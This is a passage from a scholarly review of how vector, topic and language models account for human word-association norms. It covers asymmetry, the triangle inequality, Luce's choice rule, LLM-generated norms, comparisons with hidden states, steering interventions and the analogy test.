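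Griffiths, Steyvers and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Topics in Semantic Representation*, applied all three points to word association. They trained two models on the same table, which records how often each of 26,243 words occurs in each of 37,651 passages from school and college texts. Latent semantic analysis (LSA) compresses the table to its strongest patterns, here 700 dimensions, and compares words by cosine. The topic model describes each passage as a mixture of topics, where a topic is a probability distribution over words. *Bank* can have a high probability both in a topic about finance and in one about the countryside. The association from one word to another is a conditional probability, summed over the topics *z*:

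$$P(w_2 \mid w_1) = \sum_z P(w_2 \mid z)\,P(z \mid w_1)$$

Griffiths and colleagues compared both models with the Florida norms for 4,471 cues. They also built a network from each model's predictions by linking strongly associated words. In the network built from the norms, most words have few links and a few have very many. The share of words with *k* links falls roughly as *k*⁻³. Clustering is the average share of a word's neighbours that are also neighbours of each other.

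| | Median rank of people's top response | Top response ranked first | Exponent of the fall | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norms | | | 3.00 | 0.19 |
| Raw co-occurrence | 50.5 | 10.2% | | |
| LSA, cosine | 31 | 11.5% | 1.97 | 0.27 |
| LSA, inner product | 28 | 14.2% | 1.18 | 0.63 |
| Topic model | 18 | 16.2% | 2.75 | 0.30 |

The topic model predicts responses best and comes closest to the norms on the distribution of links, though the cosine does slightly better on clustering.

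Of the 45,063 pairs of associated words in the norms, 86% were at least ten times stronger in one direction than in the other. This figure exaggerates the asymmetry because it includes pairs with responses in only one direction, even if just two people in 150 gave that response. The average numbers of links reported by Griffiths and colleagues imply that only about 7,100 pairs had responses in both directions, and that about 800 of these, or 11%, differed by a factor of at least ten. The asymmetry is still real, since *keg* strongly evokes *beer* but *beer* is unlikely to evoke *keg*.

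A cosine can't predict any of these directions. The topic model predicted 79.8% of them correctly, but the much simpler method of always choosing the more frequent word as the likelier response predicted 79.4%. The difference is not statistically significant.

### How much the triangle inequality forbids

For cosines, the triangle inequality takes this form, where each sine belongs to the same angle as the cosine:

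$$\cos(x,z) \ge \cos(x,y)\cos(y,z) - \sin(x,y)\sin(y,z)$$

If *x* and *y* have a cosine of 0.9, and so do *y* and *z*, then *x* and *z* must have a cosine of at least 0.81 − 0.19, or 0.62. With cosines of 0.7, the lower limit is −0.02, so *x* and *z* can be unrelated. Few pairs of words have cosines as high as 0.9, so the inequality seldom forces unrelated words to be close. Griffiths and colleagues concede that such cases are hard to find. One is *asteroid* and *buckle*. In LSA, *buckle* is the 41st closest of 4,470 words to *asteroid*, ahead of *tail*, *impact* and *shower*.

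The triangle inequality can also be tested only if the scale of distance is fixed. If all distances between different words lie between 1 and 2, any two of them add up to at least 2, so no three words can violate the inequality. Someone who claims only that association weakens with distance, by some unknown rule, can always choose such a scale.

Jones, Gruenenfelder and Recchia (2011) object in *In Defense of Spatial Models of Lexical Semantics* that association norms can't test the inequality at all, because a word that nobody gives as a response may still have some similarity to the cue. This objection is sound. They also repeated the analysis on 80,212 triples in which all three pairs occur in the norms. As they raised the minimum strength of the first two links, the median strength of the third rose too, with a correlation of 0.42. They take this as a sign that the inequality may hold,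 but it is weak evidence, because requiring the third link to exist removed every triple like *asteroid*, *belt* and *buckle*, and those triples were the evidence against the inequality.

### A rule for choosing responses

Jones and colleagues' main reply is to reject the first step of the objection. Vectors are a model of memory, and a person who hears *stork* still has to pick one word out of memory. For this they use a rule that R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. The probability of a response *r* to a cue *c* is their similarity *s*, divided by the total similarity of the cue to all candidate responses:

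$$P(r \mid c) = \frac{s(c,r)}{\sum_k s(c,k)}$$

Suppose *stork* and *baby* have a similarity of 4 in both directions. The similarities between *stork* and its other candidates add up to 4, while those for *baby* add up to 76, because *baby* is close to many more words. Then *stork* evokes *baby* with probability 4/8, or 0.50, and *baby* evokes *stork* with probability 4/80, or 0.05, a tenfold difference even though the similarity is symmetric.

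Jones and colleagues tested the rule with three measures of similarity, all computed from the same school texts. The first was the cosine in LSA, and the second was a measure of co-occurrence, the number of passages containing both words divided by the number containing either. The third came from BEAGLE, a model that starts each word with a random vector and then adds to it the random vectors of the words in the same sentences. In BEAGLE, *baby* ranks 22nd among the words closest to *stork*, while *stork* ranks 9,279th among those closest to *baby*.

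With Luce's rule, BEAGLE and the co-occurrence measure predicted the direction of asymmetric pairs about as well as word frequency and the topic model did. LSA performed at chance, which Jones and colleagues found puzzling. BEAGLE also reproduced the distribution of links in the norms, with an exponent of 2.22 compared with the norms' 2.25. Griffiths and colleagues estimate the norms' exponent at 3.00, so these exponents are only comparable within a paper. BEAGLE's clustering was too high, at 0.29 compared with 0.19 in the norms. Jones and colleagues call their results an existence proof, and the results do show that asymmetric responses are compatible with symmetric similarity. However, LSA's failure shows that Luce's rule doesn't predict the direction of asymmetry from every set of vectors.

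The contrast with the topic model is also smaller than it looks. Bayes' rule turns the topic model's formula into

$$P(w_2 \mid w_1) = \frac{\sum_z P(z)\,P(w_1 \mid z)\,P(w_2 \mid z)}{P(w_1)}$$

The numerator stays the same when the two words swap places, and the denominator is its sum over all possible responses, so the topic model is a case of Luce's rule with a symmetric similarity. Gruenenfelder, Recchia and colleagues (2015), in *Graph-Theoretic Properties of Networks Based on Word Association Norms*, remark in passing that the rule is implicit in the model. The ratio of *P*(*w*₂|*w*₁) to *P*(*w*₁|*w*₂) therefore equals *P*(*w*₂)/*P*(*w*₁), and the association is always stronger toward the more probable word. This would explain why the topic model and plain word frequency got almost the same score. The topic model does avoid the triangle inequality, since its numerator is a kind of inner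 product and not a distance.

### A condition on cycles of three words

Luce's rule can't produce every pattern of asymmetry. Take three words *a*, *b* and *c*, and write *D* for a cue's total similarity to all candidates. Going round the cycle from *a* to *b* to *c* and back to *a*, the product of the probabilities is

$$P(b \mid a)\,P(c \mid b)\,P(a \mid c) = \frac{s(a,b)\,s(b,c)\,s(c,a)}{D_a\,D_b\,D_c}$$

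In the opposite direction the same three similarities appear above the line and the same three totals below it. If *s* is symmetric, the two products must be equal:

$$P(b \mid a)\,P(c \mid b)\,P(a \mid c) = P(c \mid a)\,P(b \mid c)\,P(a \mid b)$$

The condition still holds if some words are popular responses whatever the cue, because multiplying each response's similarity by that response's bias puts the same three biases into both products.

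This condition follows from the formula, but Jones and colleagues neither state it nor test it, and it is unclear whether anyone has tested it on association norms. In the study of random walks it is known as Kolmogorov's criterion. The converse also holds, so if all the probabilities are above zero and every three-word cycle balances, some symmetric similarity will reproduce them exactly. Refuting a symmetric similarity therefore requires looking at three words, because asymmetry between two is never enough.

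*Lunch*, *food* and *eat* show how hard this test is with existing norms. In the Florida data, *lunch* evokes *food* with a strength of 0.205, *food* evokes *eat* with 0.406, and nobody answered *eat* with *lunch*, so the product is zero. In the other direction, the strengths are 0.083 from *lunch* to *eat*, 0.409 from *eat* to *food* and 0.011 from *food* to *lunch*, so the product is 0.00037. The products differ, but they would be equal if *eat* evoked *lunch* with a strength of only 0.0045. A response that rare has about a 50% chance of not appearing among 150 people. A proper test needs cycles in which all six strengths are large enough to measure.

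Set phrases are a likely place to find violations, because word order matters in them. If three words formed a loop of such phrases, one person in five might answer the first word of each phrase with the second, and only one in a hundred might answer the second with the first. The product of the three probabilities would then be 0.008 going forwards around the loop and 0.000001 going backwards, and no symmetric similarity could fit both.

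### Combining two kinds of similarity

Gruenenfelder and colleagues applied Luce's rule to LSA, BEAGLE, the topic model and the co-occurrence measure from the 2011 paper. They added a bias towards frequent responses and varied how strong a link had to be to enter the network, since a single cut-off might be misleading.

LSA, BEAGLE and the topic model all produced too much clustering, and the co-occurrence measure produced too little. *Wine* and *apple* may rarely occur together, but both occur with *red*, *taste* and *healthy*. A model that compares contexts, unlike one that counts only direct co-occurrence, makes them neighbours, which raises the clustering around *red*.

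Only a hybrid model, which draws some responses from a model of contexts and the rest from direct co-occurrence, matched all the properties of the network. It predicted people's five most common responses at least as well as the better of its two parts. Gruenenfelder and colleagues conclude that people switch between two representations when they produce associations.

That is one possible reading. A hybrid has more settings to adjust than either part, including the share of responses from each, and mixing a measure that clusters too much with one that clusters too little will probably give a result in between. The result is consistent with people's responses, which include both the relatedness of *ostrich* and *egg* and that of *ostrich* and *emu*. A hybrid also doesn't have to satisfy the condition on cycles, because each part has its own totals in the denominator and they no longer cancel.

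### One vector per word or two

Nematzadeh, Meylan and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating Vector-Space Models of Word Representation*, repeated the tests on word2vec and GloVe. To give these models a chance of being asymmetric, they turned dot products into probabilities:

$$P(w_2 \mid w_1) = \frac{\exp(w_2 \cdot w_1)}{\sum_j \exp(w_j \cdot w_1)}$$

This is again Luce's rule, with the exponential of the dot product as the similarity. For 7,096 cue-response pairs that also occur in reverse, Nematzadeh and colleagues computed the ratio of the probabilities in the two directions, both in the norms and in each model. They then correlated each model's ranking of these ratios with the ranking in the norms. The correlation was 0.48 for GloVe vectors trained on 6 billion words, only 0.20 for word2vec vectors trained on 100 billion words, and 0.49 for the topic model trained on the school texts, which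 contain about 8 million words.

The order of the models changes when they are compared on how well they predict which words people say. People's top response had a median rank of 11 in the large GloVe model, 13 in the large word2vec model and 23 in the topic model. Vulić and colleagues also found the topic model far behind GloVe at predicting responses. Evidently, a model can predict the responses well without predicting their asymmetry well, or the reverse.

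Nematzadeh and colleagues also report that the rule did not remove the problem with the triangle inequality. When the first two links in a triple were strong, the third often had a probability near zero in the norms, but never in word2vec or GloVe.

Their formula takes both words from the same set of vectors, but word2vec's training multiplies a word vector *w* by a context vector *c*. The product of *stork*'s *w* with *baby*'s *c* can differ from the product of *baby*'s *w* with *stork*'s *c*. A test with one vector per word therefore leaves out a possible source of asymmetry.

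In theory, this source of asymmetry should be small. Word2vec normally counts neighbours on both sides of a word, so the table of counts is symmetric, and so is PMI. By Levy and Goldberg's equation, vectors with enough dimensions would give the same product in both directions. Any difference would come from an imperfect fit, unless the vectors were trained on counts that respect word order, like those of Church and Hanks.

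Zhang, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *Circles are like Ellipses, or Ellipses are like Circles?*, tried both versions of word2vec. (The title alludes to how "ellipses are like circles" sounds more natural than the reverse.) They took the logarithm of the ratio of association strengths in the two directions and correlated it with the same quantity in the norms. For static vectors, they used a rule much like Nematzadeh and colleagues', but divided each dot product by the length of the cue's vector.

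| Model | Florida norms, 8,000 pairs | Small World of Words, 30,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec, one vector per word | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| word2vec, two vectors per word | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| fastText | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| GloVe | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| BERT-base | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| BERT-large | 0.46 | 0.49 |

The second vector clearly helps word2vec, perhaps because the product of a *w* with a *c* follows direct co-occurrence more closely than the product of two *w*'s does. GloVe did even better with a single vector per word, so a model doesn't need two vectors per word to capture asymmetry. We shouldn't expect any model to score 1, because the two collections of norms don't fully agree on asymmetry themselves. For the largest group of pairs, they correlate with each other at 0.68, and BERT-large correlates with each at 0.50.

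### Asymmetry in contextual models

BERT has no single vector for a word, so Zhang and colleagues measured its predictions instead. They collected Wikipedia paragraphs that contain both words of a pair, hid one of the words and recorded the probability that BERT gave to it. To get from *a* to *b*, they added up the probabilities of *b* and divided by the number of paragraphs that contain *a*:

$$P(b \mid a) = \frac{1}{|C(a)|} \sum_{t \,\in\, C(a,b)} P_{\mathrm{BERT}}(b \mid t)$$

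Here *C*(*a*) is the set of paragraphs containing *a*, and *C*(*a*,*b*) is the set containing both words. The divisor is a count from Wikipedia and does not depend on BERT. The ratio of the two directions therefore includes a factor of |*C*(*b*)|/|*C*(*a*)|, which favours the more frequent word. Frequency alone predicted the direction of 79% of the asymmetric pairs in Griffiths and colleagues' study, so some of BERT's score may come from this factor. Finding out how much would require comparing BERT with the counts alone.

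Zhang and colleagues also tested later models of the same type, RoBERTa, ALBERT and ELECTRA. Larger versions mostly did better, but ELECTRA's large version did worse than its small one on several relations. All of these models date from 2018 to 2020, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

In *Word associations and the distance properties of context-aware word embeddings*, Rodriguez and Merlo (2020) put 21 pairs of countries into sentences such as "A is similar to B", in both orders, and computed the cosine between the hidden states of the two names in each sentence. In 16 of the 21 pairs, the cosine was higher when the less prominent country came first, which is the order people prefer. With "essentially" and "roughly" in place of "similar to", this happened in 12 and 14 pairs, which could easily be chance.

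Even the 16 pairs don't show an asymmetric distance. BERT computes a different vector for *China* in each sentence, so the two cosines compare different points. The same problem affects Rodriguez and Merlo's finding that BERT, like people, violates the triangle inequality. They contextualised each pair of words separately, so their three cosines compare six different vectors, while the triangle inequality applies only to distances among the same three points.

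On Jones and colleagues' account, *baby* rarely evokes *stork* because *baby* has so many close neighbours, so the response in an asymmetric pair should usually have more neighbours than the cue. Rodriguez and Merlo also checked this for 18,571 pairs in which the cue evokes the response but the response doesn't evoke the cue. They used BERT's input vectors, which don't depend on context, and counted every word with a cosine of at least 0.2 as a neighbour. The response had more neighbours in only 27% of the pairs. This is not quite a test of Luce's rule, which adds up similarities instead of counting neighbours, but with these vectors the rule would probably get most directions wrong.

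Association norms thus test vectors only together with a rule that turns them into responses, and a poor result can come from either. With the LSA vectors in Griffiths and colleagues' study, for example, replacing the cosine with the inner product improved the predictions of people's top responses but made the network much less like people's, though the vectors had not changed. A good result is just as ambiguous when researchers choose the rule to suit the norms. Jones and colleagues set the number of competing responses by hand for each model, and Gruenenfelder and colleagues picked the frequency bias that best matched the clustering. Researchers would have to choose the rule using some cues and test it on others to learn about the vectors from such a fit.

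## Associations produced by language models and the hidden states behind them

When vectors fail to match association norms, nobody can look into people's memories to find out whether the vectors or the response rule is at fault. Language models make this easier to study, because researchers can collect a model's responses and also read the hidden states that led to them. They even know the response rule. From the last layer's hidden state, the model computes a score *z* for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, and a program then draws one token with probability

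$$P(r) = \frac{\exp(z_r / T)}{\sum_k \exp(z_k / T)}$$

This is Luce's rule again. The scores need not be symmetric, since the score for *baby* after *stork* and the score for *stork* after *baby* come from different hidden states. Whoever runs the model can set the temperature *T*. Suppose only two responses are possible and the odds between them are 9 to 1 at a temperature of 1. At 0.3 the odds rise to about 1,500 to 1, and at 2 they fall to 3 to 1. Temperature doesn't change the order of the responses, but it can greatly change how many different responses appear in a sample.

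### Giving the task to a model

Abramski, Improta and colleagues (2025), in *The “LLM World of Words” English free association norms*, gave the English cues from Small World of Words to Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their prompt asked for the first three words the model associated with the cue and included one example, in which *sea* leads to *water*, *beach* and *sun*. They ran it 100 times per cue, to match the 100 people who answered each cue in the human data. After they corrected spellings and merged plurals with singulars, 11,545 cues remained, with more than three million responses from each model.

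They also turned each set of norms into a network, keeping only dictionary words and pairs that occurred at least twice. The last two rows of the table compare the links between words that appear in both the human network and the model's:

| | People | Mistral | Llama | Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different responses | 116,640 | 41,369 | 105,367 | 15,275 |
| Missing responses | 9.1% | 5.6% | 3.3% | 1.7% |
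| Human links the model lacks | | 69% | 70% | 84% |
| Model links that people lack | | 51% | 81% | 24% |

Llama produced almost as many different responses as people did, but four out of five of its links don't occur in the human network. Haiku produced few different responses, and most of its links also occur in the human network. Some of the variety in the models' responses is noise. For example, Mistral often responded with *input*, *output* or *association*, which probably came from the instructions.

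To validate the networks, Abramski and colleagues simulated priming, the effect by which people recognise *nurse* faster after *doctor* than after *doctrine*. In the simulation, activation starts at the first word and spreads along the links. They used 50 target words, each paired with a related and an unrelated first word. The activation that reached the target correlated with people's reaction times at −0.63 in the human network and between −0.61 and −0.66 in the models' networks. The models' networks share less than a quarter of their links with the human one, but this test is too easy to distinguish them. For example, *pickle* has to activate *dill* more than *cane* does, which would happen in almost any sensible network.

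### How the responses differ from people's

A hundred runs of one model are a hundred samples from the same probability distribution, so their variety depends on the temperature. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* points out that the temperature behind LLM World of Words is unknown, and repeats the procedure for 490 cues at four temperatures. Qwen2.5 32B replaces Haiku, and the analysis uses only first responses. To measure how typical a response is, it takes the share of people who gave it, subtracts the average share for all human responses to that cue and divides by their standard deviation. The results at two of the temperatures are as follows:

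| | Different first responses per cue | Mean typicality |
|---|---|---|
| People | 38.4 | 1.67 |
| Mistral 7B, temperature 1 | 14.5 | 1.50 |
| Mistral 7B, temperature 2 | 33.8 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, temperature 1 | 6.8 | 1.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, temperature 2 | 27.5 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, temperature 1 | 1.4 | 2.56 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, temperature 2 | 2.6 | 2.47 |

No setting reproduces both human figures. Raising the temperature brings the variety of Mistral's responses close to that of people's, but many of the additional responses are ones that people rarely or never give. Qwen nearly always gives the same response to a given word, usually a common one. For *beach*, 47% of people answered *sand*, compared with 49% of Mistral's runs, 31% of Llama's and all of Qwen's. The study likens Qwen to a single "prototypical" participant and suggests that its larger size is the reason. The evidence for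 an effect of size is weak, because the study includes only one larger model, which also comes from a different family. A model with so little variety can't supply association strengths, because almost every estimate would be 0 or 1.

The same study finds that, for both people and models, rare cues tend to lead to more frequent words and abstract cues to more concrete ones. On average, though, human responses are as frequent as their cues, while Qwen's are nearly five times as frequent. Part of this gap may arise because the method counts each different response once, so people's many rare answers weigh as much as their common ones, while Qwen gives hardly any rare answers. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* also summarises work by Xiao and co-workers on two larger models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Their responses were also less varied than people's, but random walks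 on those responses predicted relatedness judgements nearly as well as random walks on human norms.

Vintar and Javoršek prompted three models for associations to 20 positive and 20 negative Slovene words, and found that between 14% and 23% of the responses overlapped with human ones. Two groups of people typically overlap by no more than 40%, so the models' overlap should be compared with that figure rather than with 100%. On a scale of pleasantness from 0 to 1, responses to the negative words averaged 0.37 for people and 0.25 to 0.29 for the models. For the positive words, two of the three models gave more pleasant responses than people did. Vintar and Javoršek suggest that models exaggerate the emotion because they almost never respond with a word's opposite, which people often do. They warn that 40 words are too few for general conclusions.

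Digital twins are language models that answer questionnaires in place of particular people, using data about those people. Before testing such twins, *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) compares human and model norms for words from theories of personality, stereotypes and morality. The human and model networks shared fewer than half of their words. All had a "small-world" structure, in which a word's neighbours tend to be linked to each other and any two words are only a few steps apart. The models' clusters of closely linked words matched the human clusters better than chance, but only partly. Human associations also predicted ratings of valence, arousal, dominance and concreteness better than model associations did. Hussain and colleagues found that adding human associations to text vectors improves predictions of valence, arousal and dominance,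 but given Zhang and Ma's results, one can't assume that model associations would do the same.

Models and people can also show the same pattern in their associations without being asked about it. Guilbeault and Desikan (2026) reanalysed Small World of Words and LLM World of Words in *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*. They averaged the vector differences within five word pairs, such as *man* and *woman*, to get a gender axis, and scored each response by its cosine with this axis. More abstract cues tended to get more masculine responses. Averaged over 12 sets of vectors, the correlation between a cue's concreteness and the masculinity of its responses was −0.18 for people, −0.22 for Llama, −0.18 for Haiku and −0.14 for Mistral. Of 60 separate correlations, 51 were significantly negative and three were significantly positive. All three were for model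 responses scored with ConceptNet vectors, which draw partly on expert knowledge about how concepts are related.

Guilbeault and Desikan conclude that people and models have internalised the bias. However, a correlation of −0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the variation, and it has a simpler explanation. Abstract cues tend to lead to abstract responses, with a correlation of 0.50 in the temperature study. The vectors used for scoring also place abstract words slightly towards the masculine end, whether they come from people or models. Together, these would produce a negative correlation even if gender had no influence on the responses. Ruling this out would require comparing the responses with other words that are equally concrete.

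### From responses to hidden states

All of these comparisons are between models and people. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) instead compares eight models' responses with the same models' hidden states. The models, which include Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Phi-4, are small by today's standards, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each model did two tasks with each of 5,000 frequent English nouns.

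In free association, the prompt asks for five single words in the order in which they come to mind. Each model did this 126 times per cue at a temperature of 0.7, which gives 630 responses. In forced choice, the model receives the cue with 16 other nouns and has to pick the two that are most similar or closely related to it. For each cue, a program shuffles the other 4,999 nouns and divides them into 313 sets. Every noun therefore appears with the cue exactly once, and the model makes 626 choices. Over all cues and models, this comes to 12.5 million forced-choice trials and 5 million free-association trials. The analysis then has five steps:

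1. For each model and task, count how often each cue led to each response. Weight the counts by PMI, with negative values set to zero.
2. Take the cosine between the rows of each pair of cues, as De Deyne and colleagues did with human norms.
3. Record each noun's hidden states in every layer, in four contexts. Three are prompts: a question about the word's meaning and the instructions for the two tasks. The fourth is a set of 50 sentences from the web, over which the states are averaged.
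4. Centre the hidden states and take the cosine between those of each pair of nouns.
5. Use RSA to correlate the cosines from steps 2 and 4 over 500,000 pairs of nouns.

For comparison, Schiekiera and colleagues ran the last step with fastText, with BERT and with the average of the other seven models' hidden-state cosines. They also checked how many of a noun's nearest neighbours among the hidden states were among its nearest neighbours in each of the other spaces:

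| Compared with a model's hidden states | Mean correlation | Overlap, 5 nearest | Overlap, 200 nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other models' hidden states | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Forced choice | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| FastText | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Free association | 0.18 | 0.18 | below 0.18 |
| BERT | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

The correlations are averages over all models, layers and contexts. Forced choice clearly matches a model's hidden states better than free association, which matches them no better than fastText, an unrelated model, does. For the five nearest neighbours, the two tasks perform almost equally well. Free associations thus give some information about which words are closest to a noun in the model, but little about how the thousands of other words are arranged.

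Schiekiera and colleagues describe the forced-choice result as recovering about 58% of what the other models' hidden states achieve, based on the ratio of their correlations (0.43 to 0.74). Squaring the correlations shows that forced choice explains 18% of the variance and the other models' hidden states explain 55%, a ratio of about a third.

Since the models resemble one another so closely, forced choice might reveal only what they all have in common. To check this, Schiekiera and colleagues trained a regression to predict the hidden-state cosines of noun pairs and tested it on unseen nouns. With fastText, BERT and the other models' hidden states as predictors, the average R² was 0.569. Adding forced choice raised R² by 0.022, and adding free association raised it by 0.002. (The paper reports 0.587 with all predictors, which is 0.018 above the baseline and doesn't quite fit the gain of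 0.022.) Forced choice therefore adds a little information specific to the model. The gain for free association may be too low, because the regression used raw counts to keep information about the test words out of the training, and free associations match hidden states better after PMI weighting. The weighting makes little difference for forced choice.

A classifier given only the similarities between response profiles identified which of the eight models had produced them. Its accuracy was 99.96% for forced choice and 58.7% for free association, compared with 12.5% by chance. Models also differ in their response habits, so this accuracy isn't necessarily evidence about hidden states. Mistral 7B, for example, gave invalid answers in 13% of its forced-choice trials even after repeated attempts, compared with 1 to 4% for the others.

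The match also depends on the context in which the hidden states are read. For forced choice, the mean correlation was 0.46 with the instructions for either task, so using the forced-choice prompt itself gave no advantage over the free-association prompt. It was 0.43 with the question about meaning and 0.35 with the averaged sentences. The hidden states also matched FastText and other models' hidden states better with the prompts than with the sentences, probably because a prompt about one word gives a cleaner hidden state than 50 sentences on different topics. The match with forced choice was best about 30% of the way through the layers with the three prompts and about 72% of the way through with the sentences, so a claim that word meaning is in a certain layer has to specify the context. The correlation also varied by model, from 0.55 for Gemma with the forced-choice prompt to 0.08 for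 Qwen2.5 7B with the sentences.

### Are the free associations too sparse?

Schiekiera and colleagues attribute the poor result for free association to sparse data. Both tasks give about 600 usable responses per cue, but in free association most of them are repetitions. A model gave on average only 22 different responses to a cue, out of about 18,600 different responses to all cues. In forced choice a model can pick each noun only once per cue, so its roughly 610 usable choices are 610 different nouns out of 5,000. If responses were random, two cues would share about 74 of them in forced choice and 0.03 in free association. Related cues share many more than that. But for most pairs of unrelated nouns, the free-association profiles overlap little or not at all, so their cosines are close to zero and can't be used to tell which pairs are slightly closer than others.

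This explanation fits the nearly equal overlap for the five nearest neighbours, where shared responses are common. It also fits what happened when Schiekiera and colleagues compressed the response tables to between 100 and 600 dimensions, which lets two cues count as similar if their responses are related but not identical. Compression improved the match for free association and made little difference to forced choice.

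The tasks differ in their instructions as well as in sparsity. In forced choice, the model is told to pick words that are similar or closely related, whereas in free association it is told to give associations. Vulić and colleagues found that vectors that do well on similarity often do badly on association, and cosines between hidden states may simply be closer to the relation specified in the forced-choice prompt. This distinction isn't sharp, since the example in that prompt pairs *dog* with *cat* and *leash*, and a leash is not similar to a dog. Forced choice also makes the model compare words it would never produce as responses, which gives information about weak relations that free association can't provide at any sample size.

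Discarding forced choices until the two tables are equally sparse could separate these explanations, as could rewording the forced-choice prompt to ask for associations or collecting free associations at a higher temperature. The temperature study suggests that a higher temperature would produce many more distinct responses, though some would be noise. Schiekiera and colleagues report none of these tests, so sparsity remains a plausible but unestablished explanation.

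### What an intervention would look like

Schiekiera and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. A model's responses depend on its hidden states, because the next-token scores are computed from them, but the correlation does not establish whether the features that make two nouns close in a middle layer are the ones that lead to similar responses. The responses could depend on a few dimensions that contribute little to the cosine similarity, while the cosine similarity mostly reflects dimensions that have no effect on the task.

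Schiekiera and colleagues suggest changing or removing particular activations and checking whether the similarities between responses change as predicted. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) uses a suitable procedure to study which language a model writes in. One first finds a direction *d* of length 1 in the hidden states that is thought to encode the property. One then removes it from each state *h*, where μ is the mean state:

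$$h' = h - \big((h - \mu) \cdot d\big)\,d$$

This gives all states the same value along *d* and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. One can also add a multiple of *d* and compare the effect with that of adding a random vector of the same length. If the effects are the same, the output changed because the state was disturbed, not because of the property.

For word association, *d* might be the direction that best separates food words from other nouns. One would remove it in a middle layer and repeat both tasks with all the cues. If this direction affects the responses, the profiles of *lunch* and *hospital* should become more alike, while those of *doctor* and *hospital* should hardly change. The hidden-state cosines predict how much the similarity of each pair's profiles should change, so one could test the prediction on thousands of pairs. Replacing the entire hidden state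 of *lunch* with that of *doctor* would be much less informative, because the model would probably respond as if the cue were *doctor*, which would show only that the state identifies the word.

*Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026) reports a comparable intervention on verb bias, which is how strongly a verb favours one sentence structure over another. Verb bias affects the strength of structural priming, the tendency to reuse a sentence structure that has just occurred. Editing verb bias inside steering vectors (vectors added to hidden states to change a model's output) changed the amount of priming as predicted. This is causal evidence about a graded property that psychologists measure in people, as they do association strength, but it concerns grammar rather than which words evoke each other.

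The effect of an intervention on free association is harder to interpret when a model gives several responses in a row, because each response becomes part of the input for the next. An intervention could change the fifth response directly, through the hidden states, or indirectly, through the first four words. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) separates two such routes for valence. When models wrote descriptions under steering and then reread them without it, the words alone shifted a later choice. In another experiment, the models wrote the descriptions without steering, and the researchers steered only the hidden states computed while the model processed the text. The later choice still shifted, and by more with stronger steering. An association experiment could hold the earlier responses fixed in the same way, or use only the first response.

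Even a successful intervention may not identify the representation a model normally uses. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) notes that different interventions can have the same effect on behaviour, and asks whether an effective vector recreates a naturally occurring activation. If adding the food direction to *hospital* made a model respond with *dinner*, researchers would still have to check whether the altered state resembles any that occur when the model processes ordinary text about hospital meals.

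## The analogy test and what its score measures

Association norms test how close two word vectors are. The analogy test examines the difference between two vectors, called the offset. If the offset from *man* to *woman* is the same as the offset from *king* to *queen*, the four vectors form a parallelogram, and any three of them are enough to calculate the fourth.

In 1973, before word vectors were learned from text, the psychologists David Rumelhart and Adele Abrahamson proposed the parallelogram as a model of how people solve analogies. They used a space of animal names built from similarity judgements. In 2013 Mikolov, Yih and Zweig applied the same rule to word vectors from a recurrent network. The equation *king* − *man* + *woman* ≈ *queen* became the most famous example of what word vectors can do.

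### The rule and its test sets

A question has the form *a* : *a*\* :: *b* : ?, for example *man* : *woman* :: *king* : ?. The program answers it in four steps:

1. Scale all word vectors to length 1.
2. Compute *b* − *a* + *a*\*.
3. Remove *a*, *a*\* and *b* from the list of possible answers.
4. Return the remaining word whose vector has the highest cosine with the result of step 2.

The score is the share of questions for which the program returns exactly the expected word. The vocabulary usually has tens or hundreds of thousands of words, so a random guess is almost never right.

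The Google set, which Mikolov and co-workers published in 2013, has 19,544 questions about 14 relations. They listed word pairs for each relation by hand and combined every pair with every other pair. The 506 questions about gender, for instance, come from only 23 pairs, so the set provides much less independent evidence than its number of questions suggests. About half of the questions concern countries, cities, nationalities or currencies, and 4,524 are about a single relation, between capitals and countries of the world.

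The Bigger Analogy Test Set, or BATS (Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka, 2016), is more balanced. It has 50 word pairs for each of 40 relations, in four groups: inflection (such as plurals), derivation (such as *homeless* from *home*), encyclopedic knowledge (such as capitals and animal sounds) and lexicographic relations (such as synonyms and antonyms).

Models scored much higher on the early analogy tests than on BATS. In *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, Levy and Goldberg (2014) trained word2vec on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and got 62.7% on the Google set and 54.0% on a set of 8,000 grammatical questions from Mikolov, Yih and Zweig. *Deconstructing Word Embedding Models* (Varma, 2019) reports Gladkova and colleagues' finding that a GloVe model with over 80% on the older kind of test reached only 28% on BATS. By 2019, researchers had stopped using the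 test to evaluate contextual models such as BERT. But the equation about kings and queens is still a common illustration of what vectors encode, so it matters what a correct answer shows.

### Three cosines

For vectors of length 1, dot products and cosines are the same, so the dot product of a candidate *x* with the calculated point splits into three cosines:

$$x \cdot (b - a + a^*) = \cos(x,b) - \cos(x,a) + \cos(x,a^*)$$

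Dividing by the length of *b* − *a* + *a*\* would turn the left side into a cosine, but it wouldn't change the order of the candidates, because this length is the same for all of them. As Levy and Goldberg point out, the rule therefore selects a word that is close to *b* and *a*\* but not close to *a*. *Queen*, for example, is close to *king* and *woman* and less close to *man*. The rule selects the right word when the two offsets are equal, but it can also do so when they are not.

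Levy and Goldberg also tried a rule that considers only the direction of the offset. It returns the *x* for which *x* − *b* and *a*\* − *a* have the highest cosine. Accuracy fell from 62.7% to 14.5% on the Google set and from 54.0% to 9.3% on the grammatical questions. They explain that for *man* : *woman* :: *king* : ?, this rule tends to find feminine words unrelated to royalty.

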